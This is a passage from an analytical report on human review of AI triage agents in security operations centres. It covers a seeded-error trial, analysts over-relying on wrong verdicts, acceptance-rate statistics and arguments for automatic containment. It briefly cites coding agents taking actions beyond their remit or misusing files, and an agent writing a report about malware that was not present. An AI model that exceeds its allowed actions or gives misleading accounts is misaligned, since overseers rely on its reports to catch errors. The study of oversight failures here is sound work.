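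The survey answers give a rough idea of how often a careful reviewer should object. The largest group of respondents said an experienced analyst would reach a different conclusion on 11–30% of alerts. If reviewers in such a SOC overturn only 1% of verdicts, they are probably not investigating most of the cases they approve.

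## A randomized trial of analysts reviewing an agent's verdicts

In October 2025, Microsoft released *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), an experiment that tested security analysts with deliberately planted errors. The 167 outside analysts reviewed emails that employees had reported as phishing, some with Microsoft's triage agent and some without it. The agent helped analysts recognise harmless emails, but when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email far more often than analysts working alone. Bono, who works at Microsoft, concludes that people should stop reviewing the emails the agent judges harmless. The trial's figures support that conclusion only for an agent considerably more accurate than the one it simulated.

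### Twenty-five emails and two seeded errors

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono deliberately changed some verdicts to give reviewers errors to catch. Ten malicious emails got a false "not malicious" verdict, with reasons the agent had given for harmless emails of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 carried the agent's reasons for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Five harmless emails got a false "malicious" verdict.

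Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails:

| Emails | What they were | Agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Malicious | Malicious |
| 1 | Harmless | Malicious (seeded error) |
| 19 | Harmless | Not malicious |
| 1 | Malicious | Not malicious (seeded error) |

The simulated agent therefore had a precision of 80% (four of its five "malicious" verdicts were right) and a recall of 80% (it caught four of the five malicious emails). Bono writes that both figures are close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples.

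The 52 analysts in the control group saw their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the five emails the agent had labeled malicious before the others. They could see the agent's verdicts and open its reasons, and they were told that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and didn't know an agent had sorted the queue. All three groups could see a screenshot of each email, its raw text, its links and cleaned copies of its attachments.

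A correct answer earned an analyst four points if the email was malicious and one point if it was harmless. Pay depended on each analyst's percentile for accuracy multiplied by their percentile for speed. The top tenth got $85, the second tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who finished in good faith $35.

This scheme made it attractive to rubber-stamp verdicts, or approve them without checking. An aware analyst who copied every verdict would have scored 35 of 40 points and finished almost immediately. Based on the published rates, aware analysts averaged about 33 points and control analysts about 29. Real SOCs may create a similar incentive if they judge analysts by how many cases they close.

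Bono dropped 13 responses that scored below 40% and reports that dropping them didn't change the results qualitatively. The filter could remove people who clicked at random, but it wouldn't remove an aware analyst who copied the agent, since copying gets 23 of the 25 emails right.

### Where the speed came from

The trial's best-known result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, is a calculated rate that no analyst actually reached. The aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened under automatic closure, which is how Microsoft designed the product to work. For this, Bono kept the analysts' answers on emails the agent called malicious and used the agent's verdicts on the rest.

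Bono attributes 78–87% of the gain to closing harmless emails, which analysts would no longer spend time on, and the rest to the agent's verdicts and explanations. This estimate comes from running the same calculation for the blind group.

The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. The gain shrinks if it does, or if more of the emails are malicious:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Gain with a perfect agent | Gain with 80% precision and recall |
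|---|---|---|
| 12%, as in the sample | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20%, as in the analysts' queues | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

The agent's perfect recall was measured on only 11 malicious emails, and an agent with a true recall of 72% could plausibly catch all 11. The agent's recall was near 80% in Microsoft's larger samples, so a gain of 5.0 is a more realistic estimate for a mailbox like the one in the sample, and would still be very useful to a SOC.

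The other headline result is a 77% rise in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.53 for analysts working alone to 0.93 with the agent. This result is again for a perfect agent with automatic closure. With the 80% agent, the score rose to 0.77.

But an agent with precision and recall of 0.80 has an F1 score of 0.80 without human review. Review raised precision to 0.88, because analysts rejected some false alarms, but lowered recall to 0.70, because they also rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. If missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, this review did more harm than good.

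Microsoft's marketing has overstated the result. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced the agent's general release with the claim that it "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", leaving out "per analyst minute". When both groups judged every email, the aware analysts found about 81% of the malicious ones and the control group about 82%. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) is closer to the paper because it says analysts detect malicious emails "up to 550% faster".

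### Did the analysts rubber-stamp?

Bono compares how the two groups judged emails the agent got right and emails it got wrong. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its answers show how analysts judge such emails unaided.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Aware | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | Analysts who said malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
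| "Malicious", wrongly | Analysts who said malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| "Not malicious", correctly | Analysts who said not malicious | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| "Not malicious", wrongly | Analysts who said not malicious | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

According to the paper, analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". They accepted 54% of the wrong verdicts rather than all of them, and were far more willing to accept a correct "malicious" verdict than a wrong one.

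Whether the verdict swayed them is much less clear. Each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the comparison rests on 56 answers in one group and 52 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 56 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 52),

or from about −13 to +25 percentage points. The verdict might have made analysts a good deal more careful, or it might have led a quarter of them into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the wrong "malicious" verdicts came from only five different emails. And a SOC that relied on these analysts to prevent needless containment would have let through more than half of the agent's mistakes, whatever the reason.

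The result is much stronger for wrong "not malicious" verdicts. Aware analysts missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for the control group, and the interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 46 percentage points. This looks like over-reliance, or accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants.

This trust also helped. Analysts working alone wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, and seeing the agent's verdicts cut that to 14%. Over the whole queue, the aware group got about 83% of emails right and the control group 68%. Copying the agent would have got 92% right, so by that measure the aware group trusted it too little, but the rare emails on which trusting it was a mistake were attacks.

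The verdicts may not account for the whole 29-point difference. In the aware group, the email that the agent had wrongly cleared always came after the first five, somewhere in a run of 19 harmless emails, while in the control group it could come anywhere. Analysts might relax during such a run even without seeing a verdict. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but no verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the two effects, but Bono leaves that group out of the comparison. The distinction matters less to a SOC that plans to use both the verdicts and the sorting, because it would get the combined effect.

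The paper's other evidence of diligence is that aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Its table lists 2.8 seconds per malicious email for the aware group and 1.9 for the control group, but nobody can inspect an email's links and attachments in three seconds. The figures make sense as minutes. For the aware group, five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50 minutes, close to the 50.5 in the table's last column. That column is supposedly the time per email across all emails, but it must be the total for a queue. The same calculation for the control group gives 57.5, compared with the printed 56.9.

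The order of the queue could also explain this result. Four of an aware analyst's five malicious emails were among the first five they opened, when they were still learning where to find everything. The control group's malicious emails were spread throughout the queue. The extra minutes may therefore reflect careful checking or just unfamiliarity with the task.

### Closing the harmless emails unseen

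Bono argues that analysts usually agree with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, so having them review these emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. We can check this by applying the trial's rates to 100 malicious emails. With a recall of 80%, the agent flags 80 and calls the other 20 harmless.

Analysts working alone would miss 18% of the 80 and 17% of the 20, or about 18 in total. Analysts who see the agent's verdicts and review everything would miss 12% of the 80 and 46% of the 20, or about 19. If alerts were closed automatically, analysts would still miss 12% of the 80 and would never see the other 20, for a total of about 30.

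The trial's queues had four harmless emails for every malicious one, so 100 malicious emails come with 400 harmless ones:

| Arrangement | Malicious emails missed, of 100 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 400 | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 18 | 143 | 19 hours |
| Analysts see the verdicts and review everything | 19 | 64 | 17 hours |
| Automatic closure, with analysts reviewing "malicious" verdicts | 30 | 11 | Roughly 4–6 hours |
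| Agent alone | 20 | 20 | None |

The time for automatic closure is approximate because the paper doesn't give separate timings for the emails the agent flagged. The first row might also slightly overstate the analysts' performance, since another table in the paper lists their recall as 79%, which would mean 21 missed emails.

Reviewing the "not malicious" verdicts would therefore catch about 11 of the 20 attacks that automatic closure lets through. That is a poor result for a careful reviewer, but it still seems to be meaningful protection.

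Automatic closure also misses more attacks than the agent alone, because an attack is now caught only if both the agent and the analyst recognise it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds the same effect in a mathematical model. Its detection system catches 98.4% of attacks, and its analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. If they review every alert, the combined detection rate falls to 0.984 × 0.90, or about 88.5%, while the false-alarm rate falls from 14.3% to 0.7%. These numbers are assumptions, but the detection rate falls whenever either party can dismiss an alert and the analyst sometimes dismisses a real attack.

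The best argument for automatic closure is the time it saves. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 12% are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample. An agent with 80% precision and recall would close about 880 of them, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts reviewing those 880 at 1.8 minutes each would spend about 26 hours and catch 13 of the 24, or one every two hours. They would also wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails.

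Two hours is well spent if the email would have led to a hijacked mailbox and forwarded invoices. But an employee has already found these emails suspicious enough to report, so the remaining danger is mostly to colleagues who received the same message and believed it. A SOC with a long queue of more serious alerts might reasonably spend the 26 hours on those.

Bono also points out that recall under automatic closure was not significantly different from recall without the agent. The averages were 70% and 79%, and adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the gap to 4 points, with a p-value of 0.497. But the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better, which is too wide to establish whether recall stayed within about three points of manual work, the paper's main question.

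The adjustment is hard to follow. Bono reports that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8–9 points higher than other analysts. These newer analysts made up 31% of the control group and 20% of the aware group. That difference would account for about one point of the gap, but the adjustment removed five. Other terms in the regression must account for the rest, but the paper doesn't include them.

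The last part of the defence is that agents will get better, and here Bono has a good point. If the agent's recall is r and analysts still reject 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts, the share of attacks missed under automatic closure is

1 − 0.88r.

If the agent's recall is about 93%, automatic closure would miss the same share of attacks as analysts working alone. The cloud agent that Begimher and colleagues tested had an average recall of 97.1% over ten runs, and the improved design from Tsegai and colleagues reached 96.9%. At either recall, automatic closure would miss about 15 attacks in 100, which is fewer than analysts alone and only one or two more than analysts reviewing everything. Most SOCs should then choose automatic closure for the time it saves.

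The best of the common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested caught 59.6% of attacks, and with that design automatic closure would miss 48 in 100. None of these tests involved reported phishing emails, so a SOC can't apply their recall figures to its own mail. Analysts might also behave differently with a different agent, since people who hear that an agent is right 97% of the time will probably challenge it less than people who hear 80%.

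A SOC therefore needs to know its agent's recall before it turns on automatic closure, and to keep measuring it afterwards. It can do this by having analysts examine a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. Analysts in the control group missed 17% of the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 46% in the aware group. The 46% miss rate, which Bono treats as a reason to stop reviewing these emails, is at least as good a reason to hide the verdict from reviewers.

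Badlani and Bansal, who both run security work at software companies, cite the trial in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (2026) to support removing people from steps where speed matters more than judgement. They would give routine triage to the machine but have analysts see a representative sample of what it handled, partly so that the analysts keep the skill of judging it. The trial is a better argument for this sampling than for closing everything the agent clears.

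In its documentation for the version of the agent that also handles identity and cloud alerts, Microsoft mentions improvements "in controlled evaluations" of the phishing version. Bono's trial can't show how often analysts would catch a mistake about a suspicious inbox rule, where the evidence is in sign-in logs rather than in the message.

### No repeat with security analysts so far

The trial lasted about an hour per analyst, so it can't show what happens after months of seeing mostly correct verdicts. The analysts also judged emails without taking any containment action, and they lost a few points for a wrong answer. In a SOC, a wrong approval can lock a colleague out of their account.

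Another weakness is that Bono seeded the errors on emails that the agent had judged correctly. An agent's real mistakes probably fall on harder emails, which people may also find harder. If so, the control group's 17% miss rate is too low an estimate for real errors, and it is too optimistic to expect a reviewer to catch most of them. But an agent's real reasons for a wrong verdict might contain an obvious mistake that the borrowed reasons lacked.

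Microsoft sells the agent, so the headline gains call for more caution than the awkward 46%.

Someone should repeat the trial with more seeded errors per analyst, but no published study seems to have done so with security analysts. The most similar studies measure whether AI helps but don't test what happens when it is wrong. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, studied 162 freelance administrators who manage the rules for who may sign in and under what conditions. Those with an agent's suggestions were 48% more accurate and took 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. Bono and colleagues used the same pay scale and state that they did not measure over-reliance.

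A second randomized study comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, the first about unauthorized access to cloud storage and the second about repeated failed logins. One group used an agent from Dropzone AI, and the other used ordinary tools. Accuracy on the first alert was 97% with the agent and 86% without it, and on the second it was 85% with the agent and 81% without it. The group with the agent was also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

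The "22–29% higher accuracy" advertised in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) doesn't match those figures, which amount to relative gains of about 13% and 5%. Dropzone supported the project, but the alliance said the company did not influence the findings, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

Analysts' confidence doesn't show whether they over-relied on the agent, because an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict may be exactly as confident as one who works out the right answer. Virtualization Review nevertheless infers that analysts did not over-rely on it, because both groups were about equally confident in their answers. The published accounts of the study mention no deliberately wrong verdicts, which could have tested for over-reliance. Both scenarios were also escalated alerts in which a person had to validate a malicious finding, so they don't test the error that matters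 most for automatic closure.

Evidence from live work fits the trial's pattern but can't confirm it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, followed six analysts at a university SOC who used an agent on 108 tickets. The agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, all of which the agent judged malicious and the analyst closed as benign. No analyst changed any of the agent's 38 "benign" drafts to "malicious". All 38 may have been right, but nobody independently re-investigated them, and Banstola and colleagues note that the analysts had already seen the agent's reasoning when they decided. The researchers considered controlled experiments infeasible in a working SOC.

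The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger randomized study, outside security, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they held more favourable views of AI. In Bono's trial, analysts could overrule the agent with a click, but they had to open the files to find a reason to do so.

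Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance above hallucination as a concern, but many were willing to adopt the tools because of competitive pressure. The study proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers vary the reasons, sources and confidence levels the model shows. The experiment could also test whether experienced analysts are less likely to be misled by a wrong "benign" verdict, a comparison Bono's paper doesn't report.

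## What deployments and analysts' own accounts show about approval in practice

Bono planted the errors in the phishing trial and could therefore count how many the analysts accepted. In live work, nobody knows beforehand which recommendations are wrong, so vendors and researchers measure other things, such as how often analysts accept a recommendation, how much of an agent's report they keep, and how fast they close cases. Careful and careless reviewers can produce much the same results on these measures. A few people in SOCs admit to skipping checks, and their accounts are the clearest evidence that it happens.

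### Microsoft's 89%

Microsoft has published an acceptance rate for Copilot Guided Response, which thousands of its customers use. Freitas and Gharib report that 89% of responses to the tool's recommendations were positive, counting a confirmation as positive and a dismissal as negative.

The figure is weak evidence about language models because Guided Response was the only one of the five features in Microsoft's security Copilot that did not use them at launch. A SOC agent also explains its recommendations in a fluent paragraph, which might persuade analysts to accept more of them.

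The 89% covers only cases in which the software's confidence level was fairly high. Guided Response suggests a verdict only above a confidence level at which at least 90% of suggestions should be right, which limits it to about 41% of incidents. Analysts can also ignore a suggestion without confirming or dismissing it, and Freitas and Gharib don't report how often this happens.

Even without these problems, an acceptance rate couldn't show whether analysts check. Suppose a share p of recommendations is right, and analysts accept a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

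acceptance rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Good reviewers have a high a and a low b. But very different combinations give 0.89:

| Reviewers | p | a | b | Acceptance rate | Wrong recommendations accepted, per 100 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check perfectly | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0 of 11 |
| Seldom object | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 | About 22 of 30 |
| Object only to correct recommendations | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 10 of 10 |

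About a quarter of the recommendations accepted by the reviewers who rarely object are wrong. The reviewers in the bottom row have software as accurate as Microsoft's threshold implies, but they catch none of its mistakes. Even when p is known, then, the acceptance rate doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers catch. If p is 0.90, an acceptance rate of 0.89 is compatible with any value of b from 0 to 1.

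Measuring b requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Evaluators can seed errors, as Bono did, or check what happened later, though later checks reveal needless lockouts more reliably than missed attacks.

Microsoft's accuracy figures can't fill this gap, because they measure agreement with customers' analysts. If an analyst confirms a wrong suggestion without checking it, the mistake may enter the training data as a correct answer, and the software will then appear more accurate than it is.

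Wrong suggestions may be fairly common for real attacks. In a test in one region, the model labelled 220 of 1,149 real attacks (19%) as harmless or informational. Freitas and Gharib call this mistake rare and put the rate at 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test, most of which were not attacks. The confidence threshold probably keeps some of these mistakes from reaching customers.

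Faster work isn't a sign of careful review either. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't. Adopters showed no significant change in the first two months, but in the third they resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no improvement to about 51%. The adopters had chosen to buy the product, and some may have hired more analysts at the same time, as Bono and colleagues acknowledge.

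This study is now mainly of historical interest, because the 2024 product summarised incidents and answered questions but did not run its own investigations. The study also counted an incident as resolved whether or not the verdict was right, so a team that stopped checking would have closed its incidents faster too.

### What analysts kept and what they cut

Banstola and colleagues came closer to recording approval by comparing the reports an agent drafted for 108 tickets in a university SOC with the reports analysts filed. The agent could search logs and look up addresses but couldn't change anything, so it could only recommend an action in a few sentences of its draft, and analysts approved the action by leaving those sentences in.

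The acceptance rate depends on what counts as acceptance. Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%. The 69% is high partly because it includes 38 tickets that the agent judged benign and on which it recommended no action. Analysts deleted the recommendation on 34 of the other 70 tickets.

Analysts who deleted the recommendation usually kept the rest of the report. The median similarity between draft and final report was 94% when analysts deleted the recommendation and 97% when they kept it. A vendor that measured only text reuse could have reported near-total acceptance while analysts were rejecting a large share of the proposed actions.

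The published counts imply this breakdown by verdict:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed the same verdict | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 (none to delete) |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts' changes almost always made the outcome milder. They closed 26 of the 40 "uncertain" tickets as benign and raised only 2 to malicious. They never added an action that the agent hadn't proposed. Review in this SOC therefore served mainly to prevent needless responses.

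The analysts often had a good reason. Fifteen of those 26 tickets came from a single detection rule, which flags signs of a tunnel that connects a computer to the internet through an outside service. The analysts knew that students on a university network commonly set up such tunnels, but the agent had no way to look this up. Still, an analyst who closes every such alert because students usually cause them will eventually close one that an intruder caused.

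The analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts, but their agreement doesn't show whether they checked them. Even if all 38 were right, the agent's true error rate on such verdicts could plausibly be as high as 8%.

Some of the analysts' other changes suggest that they checked the agent's work. They added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, filled gaps in the evidence by hand on 12, and asked the agent for more evidence on 6. The agent and analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. Banstola and colleagues found one clear mistake among these, which the analysts had caught. A computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. The alert linked to a page about a malicious program that uses such sites, and the agent wrote its report as if that program were on the computer.

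The agent had looked the program up, so its draft may well have included a genuine screenshot of a page about unrelated malware. The researchers had added automatic screenshots because analysts didn't trust the agent's text. In more than four weeks without screenshots, analysts used the agent on three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating its queries by hand. In the nine weeks after the change, they used it on 105 tickets.

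An analyst can use a screenshot to quickly confirm that a lookup happened and see what it returned. The harder checks are whether the result supports the verdict and whether anything important is missing, and a screenshot can't confirm either.

Analysts also deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports. They may have resolved the uncertainty first, but later readers of the ticket can't see that the agent reported any.

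This was probably a favourable setting for careful review. Managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, who were less likely to miss the agent's mistakes, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The analysts chose which tickets to bring to the agent, and no approval led to an account being disabled. A tired analyst with a queue of containment requests might review them less carefully.

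### Using a language model without approving anything

Other live studies concern language models that answer questions or draft documents, so they are weaker evidence about approval. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts used it to make sense of evidence and build context, "rather than for making high-stakes determinations".

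CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from Australia's national science agency, similarly reports that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. Each analyst queried the model about seven times a month on average, so analysts presumably handled most alerts without consulting it.

A log of queries doesn't record what an analyst did with the answers, so it can't establish that these analysts kept the decisions to themselves. About 31% of the queries involved understanding commands, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does, reads that it installs a routine update, and closes the alert. The model's answer has effectively settled the case, although the analyst never asked for a verdict. CSIRO plans a follow-up that will compare two years of queries with analysts' own accounts, which could show how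 often this happens.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of fieldwork in a multinational company's SOC. Two researchers worked with its staff to build tools that wrote log searches, drafted reports on the causes of incidents, and found computers that had stopped reporting to the security software. None of the tools could contain an attack.

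Analysts treated the tools' output as "provisional hypotheses". They adopted a tool only if they could inspect its results quickly, the results were consistent, and it saved more work than checking them required. The last condition could mean that a tool's regular users are less careful than the team as a whole. An analyst who checks everything may find that the tool saves no time and stop using it, while one who checks little finds it very useful.

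Some errors were easy to notice. Analysts complained when an early version of the search tool filled in generic or invented values, and a bad search often visibly fails when someone runs it. A wrong explanation of an incident is harder to notice because it can look reasonable. One new recruit regularly began investigations with the tool that drafts such explanations, and another analyst said of a tool, "It helps with things I don't know". People who rely on a tool for knowledge they lack are poorly placed to spot its mistakes.

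One of the tools drafted emails about computers that had stopped reporting and waited for an analyst to edit or send them. Hahn and colleagues don't report how often analysts changed a draft.

The company's AI governance team exercised firmer control. The researchers wanted the model to call internal systems by itself, which their original proposal hadn't covered. They discussed this with the team but didn't get a new approval, so analysts kept supplying the data by hand. In effect, the company withheld standing authorisation for these calls, even though this made the tool less useful.

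### What practitioners admit and what they fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They asked each participant to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews. The researchers chose the five risks themselves and acknowledge that raising them may have made the risks seem more important.

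The researchers separated what participants had experienced from what they only expected. A few participants said from experience that they don't always verify a model's output. The real number may be higher, since people can be reluctant to admit this to an interviewer. Others described careful review, and one engineer said that experienced colleagues check the output by hand.

One CISO at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already deployed a language-model application that triages impossible-travel alerts like the one for the London and New York sign-ins.

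In the most vivid description of rubber-stamping, a SOC manager predicted that people would start to trust a tool, skip one review because it was easier, and then skip reviews "again and again" until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing. The researchers recorded this as something the manager envisioned, so it isn't evidence that the manager's team had skipped reviews. The manager had seen mistakes that a review should catch, as a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspected data theft.

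Participants gave seven human causes of over-reliance. The study didn't test them, but each suggests a pattern that a SOC could look for:

| Cause | Participants' explanation | What a SOC might find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more | Junior analysts accept more wrong verdicts than senior ones |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Analysts get worse at cases they handle without the tool |
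| Normalisation | Growing trust turns into uncritical acceptance | Refusals decline although the agent hasn't improved |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts use the output as a shortcut | Approvals get faster as the queue grows |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less capacity to evaluate | Analysts accept more wrong verdicts late in a shift |
| Presentation bias | A coherent explanation persuades even when it is wrong | Analysts accept more wrong verdicts when they see the reasons |
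| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with AI | Analysts check more when they must sign for the decision |

Over-reliance could have several causes at once, and removing one might not help with the others. For example, hiring more analysts would relieve time pressure in a SOC, but the new analysts could be persuaded just as easily by a good explanation. Many participants wanted models to give reasons and sources so that people could check the output. But one engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers, which suggests that explanations can sometimes make over-reliance worse.

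Practitioners' recommendations are also a poor guide to what they do. Nearly all the participants mentioned retrieval, in which software supplies the model with relevant documents or records, as a safeguard, but only one reported using it. Human review may be more common, since participants described it as standing practice, but the researchers warn that people may overstate how thoroughly they validate a model's output.

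The study's tables warrant similar caution because they mark a challenge or safeguard as based on experience if even one participant had experienced it. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, objected that this can make a finding seem better grounded in practice than it is.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Software developers have more experience of approving an agent's individual actions. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, often stop to ask for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default.

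About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. People who approve routine requests with little scrutiny may therefore still look closely at some dangerous ones, if they recognise the danger.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users approve 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This figure has the same weakness as Microsoft's 89%. If nearly all the requests were harmless, attentive users would approve nearly all of them.

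One experiment is more informative because the researcher knew which actions exceeded the agent's remit. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of those actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even fewer of them than approving each action separately did. This is some evidence against replacing action approval with standing authorisation, at least when ordinary users write the rules.

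Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information. A few reports involved both.

One example is a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A SOC analyst asked to isolate a server faces a similar problem if the request doesn't mention that the server runs the company's backups. The reports can't show how often review fails, because a developer who refuses a harmful request has little reason to write about it.

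These results don't transfer directly to a SOC. One developer complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", whereas a SOC analyst may get only a few dozen requests in a shift. Developers also set the agent's task themselves, so they can check whether a request fits it, and they can often restore a damaged file from an earlier version. An analyst has to judge what happened on somebody else's computer, possibly from evidence an intruder has altered.

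Analysts are paid to be suspicious, which may make them more careful than developers. But they could plausibly become inattentive in the same way if nearly every request they saw was fine.

### The numbers that are missing

No public deployment study appears to have measured how often SOC staff approve a wrong containment action proposed by a language-model agent. There also seems to be no public data on how long they spend on each request, how many requests they refuse, or how many approved actions are later reversed.

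A SOC's own software can record how long an analyst takes to answer an approval request. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and the analyst answers after ten seconds, the analyst can't have made that check. A long delay is harder to interpret, since the analyst may have been investigating or doing something else.

Counting reversals would reveal many of the needless lockouts that a reviewer approved, but not the attacks that both the agent and the analyst judged benign. Finding those attacks requires investigating closed cases again, and Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets in their study.

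## The argument that attacks move too fast for approval

The lack of data on approval times hasn't stopped security vendors from arguing that approval takes too long. Kohgadai describes a team that needs half an hour per investigation as "defending at human speed against machine-speed offense". ReliaQuest (2026), which sells an AI platform for SOCs, calls containment a race that manual response "cannot win". Set out in full, the argument is:

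1. Intruders spread from the first computer to others within minutes.
2. Getting a person's approval takes longer than that.
3. An attack that spreads costs far more than a needless containment.
4. So the agent should contain attacks without asking.

The first premise is true of many attacks. The second is true of many SOCs today, mostly because of how they organise the work. Whether the third is true depends on what the agent would switch off, so the conclusion is right for nearly any laptop but can be wrong for a hospital's login server.

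### How fast intruders spread

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The averages for 2021 to 2024 were 98, 84, 62 and 48 minutes. ReliaQuest's *Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes, also down from 48, and a fastest time of 4 minutes. Both companies sell faster response, so they have an interest in reporting short times. But they have different customers and similar averages, so half an hour is probably about right for the intrusions they count.

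Average breakout time depends a good deal on which intrusions are counted. CrowdStrike explained in its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) that it averaged only the intrusions in which it had detected movement to another machine and knew which group was responsible. If it still works this way, the average leaves out every intrusion that somebody stopped before it spread. Slow intruders are easier to stop in time, so the remaining intrusions are disproportionately fast. For example, a SOC that contained every intrusion within an hour would never record a breakout time above 60 minutes, however slow its attackers were.

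An average also says little about the case in front of an analyst. CrowdStrike (2022) reported an average of 84 minutes for criminal intrusions in the year to June 2022, but in 30% of them the intruder spread in under 30 minutes. A simple curve reproduces this. If an intruder who hasn't yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute, the share who have spread after d minutes is

F(d) = 1 − e^(−d/m),

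where m is the average breakout time. With m at 84 and d at 30, this gives 30%, which matches CrowdStrike's figure. With m at 29, about 16% of intruders spread within 5 minutes and half within 20, while 13% take more than an hour.

The curve is a rough guide, and it probably overstates how many intruders spread within the first minute. It implies that one in 65 spreads within 27 seconds, which is CrowdStrike's record, so if the company timed hundreds of breakouts in 2025, it should have seen several that were faster.

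Some attackers don't need to spread. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data from cloud applications in under five minutes, without moving to another machine. The intruder in our London and New York example didn't need to spread either. The forwarding rule appeared seven minutes after the New York sign-in and then began sending invoices out. Breakout time doesn't capture these losses, which makes the first premise stronger.

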